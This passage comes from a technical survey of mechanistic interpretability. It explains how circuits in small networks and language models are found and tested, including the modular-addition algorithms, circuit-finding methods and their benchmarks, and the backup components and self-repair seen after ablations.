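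Méloux and colleagues suggest three responses. Researchers could adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several criteria at once. They could stop expecting a unique explanation when they only want to predict or control the network, although the problem remains if they want to understand it. Or they could accept that several valid theories may coexist, as in some other sciences. The second response still leaves some inferences from a circuit unsafe. In the example above, all six circuits produce the same outputs on the four inputs, but they imply conflicting results if h1 and h2 are deleted.

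### Trying to break the tie

Stricter criteria help up to a point. In 2026 an online series called "Which Circuit is it?" repeated the enumeration on small networks trained on logic gates and compared the best candidates, circuits 34 and 44. The two did equally well on noisy inputs and on inputs far from the training data, so the third post, *Poking and editing the circuits*, tested interventions. Changing neurons shared by the circuit and the full network, within their normal range, slightly favoured circuit 34. Pushing those neurons to extreme values revealed little, because tanh neurons flatten out at extremes and most candidates passed. Changing the neurons outside the circuit had little effect within the normal range, but at extreme values every candidate failed, so neurons that looked irrelevant could still alter the behaviour.

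*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the next post, reports four patching tests. The first two check whether patching the circuit's activations from the original input into a run on an altered input restores the answer, and whether altering those activations destroys it. Several candidates had perfect scores on both. The other two tests make the same checks on everything outside the circuit, and only Circuit 34 had the top score on both of these. The outside tests would reveal a backup mechanism, which a study that patches only its own circuit would miss.

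Circuit 34 specifies which neurons to keep, but several different sets of connections among those neurons scored the same on every test, so the answer was still not unique. The networks were tiny and the four scores came from four inputs, so the success of the outside tests only suggests that they might work on larger models.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, asks when equivalent circuits arise. Its experiments also used small networks trained on logic functions. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. As tasks became simpler, the network had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits for it. The effect of width is discouraging for language models, which are vastly wider. *All Circuits Lead to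 Rome* reports circuits for the same language-model task that perform well and barely overlap. There is also a theoretical reason to expect backup components. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), other researchers have shown that training on hierarchically structured data tends towards symmetric solutions that spread predictive power over several components, so that the others can compensate when one is ablated.

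### How a transformer adds on a circle

Logic gates give a network little to learn, but modular addition requires a real algorithm, and researchers have worked out in detail how small transformers do it. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P, as on a clock face. With P = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on this task with P = 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. The algorithm they found in the trained network has four steps.

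1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, places each number n on a circle at the angle w × n, where w = 2πk / P, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k is the frequency, and the network uses several at once.
2. The attention heads and the MLP neurons combine the two inputs a and b into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

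   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. The network adds these scores over all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For P = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for a, and −0.22 and −0.97 for b. Step 2 gives 0.62 and 0.78, which are the cosine and sine for 1, the correct answer. Step 3 gives the scores in the second column below. The third column gives the scores for k = 2.

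| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but adding a second increases its lead over the next-highest answer from 0.38 to 1.60. The second frequency matters more when P is large. With P = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding several frequencies separates the correct answer from all the others.

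### What the frequencies predict

Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies with substantial weight in the embedding, but the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A researcher who knew this algorithm but had examined only the embedding might have predicted that the network used all six, and would have been right about five.

The five frequencies tightly constrain the output weights. The matrix that turns the 512 neurons into scores for the 113 answers has 57,856 entries. The algorithm implies that this matrix should be built from ten patterns across the answers, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, so 5,120 numbers would determine it. Nanda and colleagues found that this description left an error of less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. This is an unusually clean case of structural correlation, because the embedding's frequencies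 reappear in the output weights.

Individual neurons follow the same pattern. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance in activation. The output weights of each such neuron contained only the cosine and sine of that same frequency, so once the frequency is known from the neuron's activity, two more numbers are enough to predict its 113 output weights. The formula fits the remaining 79 neurons less well. Knowing the algorithm also isn't enough to predict which neurons will handle which frequency, or to explain why this network uses frequency 14 and not 15. When P is prime, renumbering the inputs turns any frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favor any of them.

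Ablations supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores harmed performance substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten predicted directions in the neurons' activations, the loss (the error measure used in training) halved. When they removed only those directions, the network did worse than random guessing. They found broadly similar results for other depths, amounts of training data and prime moduli. However, they could see the whole network while they worked out the algorithm, so they did not predict one part from another before seeing both.

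Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the network gradually replaced its memorised answers with the circular algorithm. Its accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect throughout, so researchers who looked only at those pairs would not have noticed the change in mechanism.

### The clock and the pizza

Numbers arranged on a circle do not determine what the network does with them. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second algorithm that starts from the same circles. Their work is summarised by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In the "clock" algorithm, which is the one Nanda and colleagues found, the network adds the two angles. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points instead:

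mean = ½ [cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)]

For a = 3 and b = 5 with P = 7, the average is the point (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of about 206 degrees. Doubling the angle and subtracting a full turn gives 51 degrees, the position of the number 1. The later layers can therefore recover the answer from the average, but the average's distance from the centre depends on the inputs. It is 0.62 for 3 and 5, 1 for 4 and 4, and 0.22 for 2 and 6, although all three pairs have the same sum. Two inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle almost cancel, so the signal at that frequency is weak, whereas in the clock the combined point is always at distance 1. One can therefore tell the algorithms apart by holding the sum fixed, varying the difference between the inputs, and checking whether the signal at each frequency changes.

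Small design choices can decide which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with attention weights that were either learned or fixed at a uniform value, and the fixed version learned the Pizza algorithm. Some networks used both the Pizza and Clock algorithms at once. A researcher who has observed only the embedding can therefore predict which frequencies the later layers will use, but not which operation they will perform on them. Inferring the operation requires another premise, such as knowledge of the attention pattern.

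### A dispute over shuffles

Addition modulo P is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The shuffles of five cards form another, where combining two shuffles means performing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used their understanding of modular addition to ask whether networks solve other group tasks in the same way. McCracken and colleagues describe the proposed general algorithm as treating each group element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The diagonal entries of a rotation by angle θ sum to 2 cos θ, so the general algorithm gives the scores of the Fourier algorithm as a special case.

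Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and concluded instead that the networks used cosets. These are sets of elements that share some property, such as the 24 of the 120 shuffles of five cards that send the first card to the third position. If the first shuffle sends a card to the third position and the second sends whatever is there to the fifth, the combined shuffle sends the card to the fifth. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle without any matrix multiplication.

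The two accounts are mathematically easy to confuse. Any function that records only where a shuffle sends the first card is a constant plus entries from one particular family of matrices. A network that merely tracks cards would therefore also concentrate its activity in a single family, which is the sort of pattern the matrix account predicts. Two groups of researchers had every weight of similar small networks and still disagreed about the algorithm, so complete access does not by itself settle what a mechanism is. McCracken and colleagues regard the later result as refuting the claim that matrix multiplication is the universal algorithm.

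### One algorithm at a coarser level

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which states that a number's remainders modulo small numbers with no common factor determine its remainder modulo their product. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. A network could add modulo 15 by finding the sum's remainders modulo 3 and 5 separately and choosing the answer that fits both.

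Most frequencies don't divide the modulus evenly, so the theorem does not apply to them exactly. A neuron with frequency 11 and modulus 66 responds identically to 1, 7, 13 and so on in steps of six, and these numbers form a coset. With modulus 67, a step of six changes the neuron's angle by only 1/67 of a turn, so the neuron responds to numbers six apart in nearly the same way. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. They propose that each neuron responds to an approximate coset containing the right answer, and that the network outputs the answer that the most neurons support.

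Their model also links a neuron's input weights to its output weights. If the input weights peak at s_A for the first number and at s_B for the second, the output weights should peak at s_A + s_B. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, a neuron tuned to 2 and 3 should have its largest output weight for the answer 5. The input weights then determine all the output weights up to one overall scale. This is a stronger link than the one Nanda and colleagues reported, but the main experiments mostly test the input side. McCracken and colleagues fitted sine waves to the signals that neurons receive, in networks of one to four layers. Test accuracy stayed perfect when they replaced every neuron in the MLP networks with its fitted version. In transformers with more than one layer, neurons in later layers needed additional terms.

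They also prove a result about how many frequencies a network needs. If the network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a probability of one half and six for 90 per cent. The five that Nanda and colleagues found lie between these, although the theorem gives a sufficient number and not the number that training will choose. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds only about two frequencies. In the experiments of McCracken and colleagues, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically with the modulus.

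That prediction does not hold for every architecture. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, or 56 for n = 113. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, so using the first network's count to predict the others' would overestimate it about tenfold. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the change occurs. They tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for shuffles, so their proposal for groups between those two extremes remains a conjecture.

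The clock and the pizza can be counted as one algorithm or two, depending on what the researcher wants to predict. The abstract description they share is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network uses, or which answers a neuron favours. It cannot predict how the signal weakens when the inputs lie on opposite sides of a circle, because the two differ in this respect.

### A pattern that depends on the right coordinates

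Modular multiplication shows how analyzing a network with the wrong frequencies can hide its structure. Networks also learn this task after a long delay, but earlier researchers found activity spread over all frequencies and concluded that multiplication uses a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the spread to the analysis, which used the frequencies natural to addition. With the frequencies natural to multiplication, the embedding is sparse and the neurons again fall into groups by frequency.

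The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Multiplying 5 by 4 then means adding their exponents, 5 and 4, to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The answer is 3³ = 6, which is correct because 5 × 4 = 20 is 6 modulo 7. A researcher with the right coordinates could predict how the output weights are organised from a few frequencies. In the wrong coordinates, the same network appears to have no regularity, so a failure to find structural correlation may reflect only the method used.

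### Networks built to have a known circuit

In the examples so far, researchers had to work out the circuit themselves, but they can also build a network around a known circuit. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Researchers can then run a circuit-finding method on the model and count what it misses. But compiled weights look unlike trained ones, and a method may succeed on them because they are so tidy. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, addresses this with small transformers trained to match a known program when researchers intervene on both. Their weights come from gradient descent, but the training forces the network to follow the program, which ordinary training does not do.

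The difference between built and trained models seems to matter. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, hard-coded circuits met a set of idealised criteria, similar in spirit to faithfulness, completeness and minimality, while circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. A good score on a compiled model therefore shows that a method can find a clean circuit where one exists, but not that an ordinary network contains one.

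In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers with almost all weights kept at zero, but left the networks free to learn their own algorithms. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, they could isolate circuits small enough to trace by hand, and smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Because there are so few connections, researchers can check the claim that a component receives nothing from the rest of the network by reading the weights. Applying what they learn to an existing dense model is harder, because the sparse model is a separate network and may have learned a different algorithm for the same task, as the clock and pizza networks did. To address this, the OpenAI group experimented with trained links between a sparse and a dense model, but each link is an approximation that researchers also have to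 verify.

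## How circuits are found in language models, and what the methods miss

A language model contains too many possible circuits to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12), so there are 2¹⁴⁴ ways to choose which heads to keep, a 44-digit number. Researchers therefore use search methods, each of which measures only certain things about a component. A component may be left out of the circuit because it does nothing or because the method can't detect what it does.

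### Working back from the answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference between the two scores (the logit difference) was 3.56.

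Their main tool was path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, whereas path patching changes it only for chosen receivers. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one with three unrelated names, and store the activations.
2. Choose a head and a set of receivers. Rerun the original sentence, but give the receivers the head's output from the altered one. The change may pass through MLP blocks on the way, but not through other attention heads.
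3. Recompute everything after the receivers and record how far the logit difference falls.
4. Make the heads with large effects the new receivers, and repeat.

Wang and colleagues began with the final scores as the receiver. Three heads in the later layers, the name movers, had the largest positive effect. They attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two other heads lowered the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads that lower the name movers' attention to "John". These four depend on heads that detect the repetition of "John", including induction heads. In this circuit the induction heads supply a pointer to the first "John" instead of continuing a repeated sequence, so someone who knew them only from the earlier work would have predicted their role wrongly.

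The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over altered sentences, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.

The researchers left the MLP blocks running throughout. Removing any single block other than the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first destroyed the behaviour, so testing blocks one at a time understates their importance. The altered sentences also call for a name at the end, just as the originals do, so patching a component that only signals "a name comes next" changes nothing. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it offers a name at all.

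### Searching automatically

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the patching. It starts from the whole computational graph and visits the edges from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from the altered input and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge and continues on the reduced graph, so each decision depends on earlier removals. The result also depends on the threshold and on how the change is measured, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes.

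ACDC needs a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂x_v

Here z_u is the output of u on the original input, z′_u is its output on the altered input, x_v is the input to v, and M is the measure of performance. The gradient ∂M/∂x_v is the rate at which M changes as the input to v changes. Computing every term in the formula takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

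The weakness is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the original run. If performance stays flat for small changes and collapses for larger ones, the gradient is zero and so is the score. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over m points between the two inputs:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂x_v, with the gradient taken at the input e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 1 to m

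where e and e′ are the token vectors of the original and altered inputs. With either version, the researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

A third family, which includes Edge Pruning, learns a mask. Each edge receives an adjustable number that determines whether it carries its original activation or the altered one, and gradient descent tunes all these numbers together. The aim is to

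minimise distance(output of G, output of C), subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ s

where G is the full graph, C the circuit, |C| and |G| their numbers of edges, and s the required sparsity. With 30,000 edges and s = 0.98, the circuit may keep 600. Because the method judges the edges jointly, it can find combinations that a test of single edges would miss. But the sparsity requirement works against duplicates: if two edges do the same job, dropping one saves an edge and costs nothing.

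### Attribution graphs

The methods above treat a whole head or MLP block as one unit. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, instead use learned features as nodes and describe the computation on a single prompt. Building a graph first requires a transcoder, a module trained to imitate an MLP block using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build the graph.

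The researcher swaps each MLP block for its transcoder and adds an error term, the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's. If the block outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the transcoder (1.8, 1.3), the error term is (0.2, −0.3). With these corrections the new model gives exactly the original output, but only on that prompt, because the errors differ from one input to the next. The researcher also freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the on-or-off state of each nonlinearity. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the model is then linear around that prompt, so the influence of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

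A(s → t) = a_s × (d_s · J · r_t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction s writes, r_t is the direction t reads, and J is the matrix by which the frozen network carries a vector from where s writes to where t reads. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes at most the 7,500 most influential features in the graph, and researchers often prune it further to make it readable.

The graph leaves four kinds of structure unobserved:

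- Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph contains no account of how the model computed them.
- The frozen attention patterns show where a head looked, but the graph omits what made it look there.
- Features that were inactive on the prompt are absent, including any that would have become active if another feature had been missing.
- The graph says nothing about other prompts.

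Two scores measure how much the error terms matter. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that flows through features. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' incoming influence that comes from features, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more. This is a different sense of completeness from whether a circuit includes its backups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies both scores to smaller graphs of grouped features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trains transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score is expected to be lower because losses accumulate along a path. If features supply 95 per cent of the input at each of four steps, they carry 81 per cent of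 the influence from end to end.

Good scores do not guarantee that a person can understand the graph. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How the methods score

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares circuit-finding methods on shared models and tasks, and scores each method over a range of circuit sizes. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, with 1 meaning the same performance as the full model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the two measures as

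CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1

Higher CPR and lower CMD are both better, but the two metrics can rank methods differently. A circuit for the indirect-object task that kept the name movers but dropped the two heads that counteract them might reach a faithfulness of f = 1.2. This score would raise CPR, but it would also add an error of 0.2 to CMD because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

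*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG had the best average performance in the benchmark's original 2025 comparison. In a competition on the benchmark later that year, combinations of several methods did well, as did techniques that filter out components with unstable contributions, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). In early 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested RelP, a gradient method that blocks or replaces the gradient at some nonlinear steps, on Llama 3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison covered one model family and took its figures for the older methods from the original benchmark.

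These scores all measure faithfulness, not whether the circuit is the right one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method produces provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. The paper describes an attempt to create more realistic models with known circuits by training 30 candidates to follow compiled programs, but only 8 passed its check.

Even faithfulness depends on which connections stay active during the test. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected any of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. In such cases, much of the apparent accuracy came from connections that were nominally excluded from the circuit.

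### Either one, or both together

Suppose components A and B both carry a signal on the original input, and either alone is enough to produce the behaviour, like heads P and Q described earlier. A search that removes one component at a time gives both a score of zero, although removing both at once destroys the behaviour.

Now suppose the behaviour needs both A and B. Removing either one stops the behaviour, so this test finds both. Many researchers also run the opposite test, copying one activation at a time from the original run into a run on an altered input to see what restores the behaviour. Restoring only A or only B does nothing, because the other is still missing. The table shows how the output changes in each test, with 1 for the full behaviour and 0 for none.

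| How A and B combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A only | Restore B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Both required (AND) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Contributions add (ADDER) | 1 → ½ | 1 → ½ | 1 → 0 | 0 → ½ | 0 → ½ |
| B acts only if A is missing | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, names the first three gates and turns the pattern into a procedure that runs a search twice, once by removing activations and once by restoring them. Edges that only the removal search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the restoration search finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must find circuits of similar size, or the procedure will mislabel some ADDER edges.

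Chen and colleagues tried this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Removing two edges of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two edges of an ADDER gate did much more. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, but that was nearly guaranteed because the removal search had already rejected these edges. They report that OR gates typically join several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that the task needs.

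The search methods differ in how much of an OR gate they recover. ACDC typically finds half of a two-edge gate. If it tests the edge from A first, the behaviour doesn't change, so it deletes that edge. Removing the edge from B then makes the behaviour collapse, so it keeps that one. The order of the tests determines which edge survives, which is one reason repeated searches can return different circuits. Learned masks also recover OR gates only in part. Methods that estimate effects from a single gradient recover none of them in Chen and colleagues' analysis. If the gate is written as min(1, A + B) and both inputs are 1, a small change to either leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and the estimated effect are zero.

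Averaging the gradient, as EAP-IG does, helps in this toy case. As the input moves from the altered version to the original, A and B rise together from 0 to 1. The output rises with them for the first half of the way and then stays flat, so the average gradient for each is ½, and so is its score (ignoring the sign). But an AND gate, max(0, A + B − 1), also gives ½ and ½, and so does an ADDER. A researcher can use the scores to find both parts but not to tell how they combine, and so still can't predict what removing one of them will do.

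The last row of the table is harder for every method. B is inactive on the original input because A is doing the job, and inactive on the altered input because there is no signal. Restoring B's original activation therefore has no effect, and the difference z′ − z in the EAP formulas is zero whatever the gradient. The only way to find B is to remove A first and repeat the search.

### Backups in a real model

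Wang and colleagues found such components by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they removed all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then repeated path patching on the damaged network and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers and the other four in various other ways.

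Faithfulness had not revealed that anything was missing. A simpler circuit without the backups, and without the heads that oppose the answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test for completeness. If M is the model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference, then

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

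should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to try. For random sets and for whole classes of heads, the gap was small. But a search that built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. So even the circuit that included the backups omitted something that could do most of the work under the right damage. The sets that exposed the gap usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

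Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, refuted this as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also disrupts whatever later layers do with its output.

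To find out why, they ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured how the later layers responded. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer, which is the hydra effect of the title. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score at the middle layers, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream changes, almost all of it from the MLP blocks.

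These responses support different predictions. A head that increases its contribution is a substitute and can do at least part of the missing job. An MLP block that stops lowering the score is a counterweight and may be unable to produce the answer at all. If a component adds 1.0 to a score and a counterweight that depends on it subtracts 0.7, removing the component lowers the score by only 0.3, even though nothing has replaced it. A small drop after an ablation is therefore not enough to conclude that the network contains a second mechanism for the behaviour.

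### Self-repair on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on samples of general text, in Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes and in Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and computed

self-repair = (change in the right token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

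If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. This self-repair was found for many later heads in every model family studied, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, in which case the model did better without the head.

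Part of this repair needs no backup component. Before the final scores, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller, and every remaining contribution grows:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half of the head's contribution, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Replacing a head's output with zero shrinks the stream most, so a researcher who does this risks mistaking a side effect of the intervention for a property of the network.

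Another part of the repair comes from neurons that compensate for the lost contribution. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most replaced at least 10 per cent of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. In one Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens, so finding the compensating neurons on one prompt does not reliably show which neurons will compensate on another.

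Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can still work despite self-repair, because a search only has to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important one usually still stands out after partial repair. They worry more about borderline components and narrow tasks where the repair is nearly total. They also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. If so, inferring an induction head's upstream partner would be safer than making a similar inference about name movers.

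Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on general text without any ablation. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is due, and that the first to act may remove the signal, leaving the later ones inactive. When they gave the later heads the residual stream that the earlier ones normally read, the later heads began copying names. On this view the backups are ordinary components that happen to be inactive on one task, and a study of that task alone would not show what they do. The hierarchical structure of the training data is another possible source of this redundancy, and *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) argues that the redundancy increases as models grow.

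### Later tests

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a counterweight to newer models. The researchers compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they deleted the contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer instead wrote in the same direction as the deleted contribution, partly replacing it. They caution that this compensation may be a separate mechanism from the usual correction.

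Most of the model families showed this interaction, but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not. The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2, so findings about redundancy there may not hold for newer models.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation in general is a fixed opposition between neurons that exists before ablation. In its account, a later neuron always pushes against an earlier one, and ablation only releases the push. Its main example is a neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it. If the account holds widely, researchers could look for compensating neurons in the intact model.

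Counterweights may not explain everything, though. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied Pythia-410M by removing, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from the text. With each removal, the backup response grew and the heads that normally suppress copying became less active. By the tenth removal, their suppression had almost vanished. The backup response did not appear when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, so patching one path at a time would have missed it.

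*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found little sign of redundancy in four models' circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. After the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 was removed, a second run of EAP-IG on the remaining graph found almost nothing that could do the task. The paper concludes that there was no strong, compact backup, but notes that the search could have missed one that was spread over many edges or that a different search objective would favour. Redundancy thus seems to vary by task, so researchers have to test for it in each case.

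### What one can say about a component outside the circuit

A circuit's boundary means something different for each method:

| Method | What exclusion of a component indicates | What could still be true of it |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | It had little direct effect on the chosen receivers for these inputs | It acts when other heads are missing, or carries information common to both inputs |
| ACDC | Removing it changed little, given the edges still present | It duplicates a component in the circuit |
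| EAP | Small changes to its output would hardly matter | Large changes would matter, as in an OR gate |
| EAP-IG | Its output was similar on both inputs, or performance was insensitive to it on average | It is a backup that was idle on both inputs |
| Learned masks | The chosen edges perform well enough without it | It does the same job as an edge in the circuit |
| Attribution graph | It was inactive on this prompt, or its influence was small in the frozen model | It affects where heads attend, or lies within an error term |

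If a circuit is faithful, the components outside it are jointly unnecessary on the tested inputs while the circuit is intact. That is enough to explain how the model normally produces an answer. But removing a behaviour, or showing that the model has no other way of producing it, requires knowing what the outside components can do once the circuit is removed.

The evidence for that claim has to come from ablating the circuit and searching again, as in the studies of name movers and animacy. To the same end, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes recovering self-repair backups by ablating components together, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a search that accounts for interactions between components. The obstacle is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, which is a manageable number of experiments, but it has 487,344 triples, and its 36,864 MLP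 neurons form about 680 million pairs.

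## Repeating the discovery: do different runs find the same circuit?

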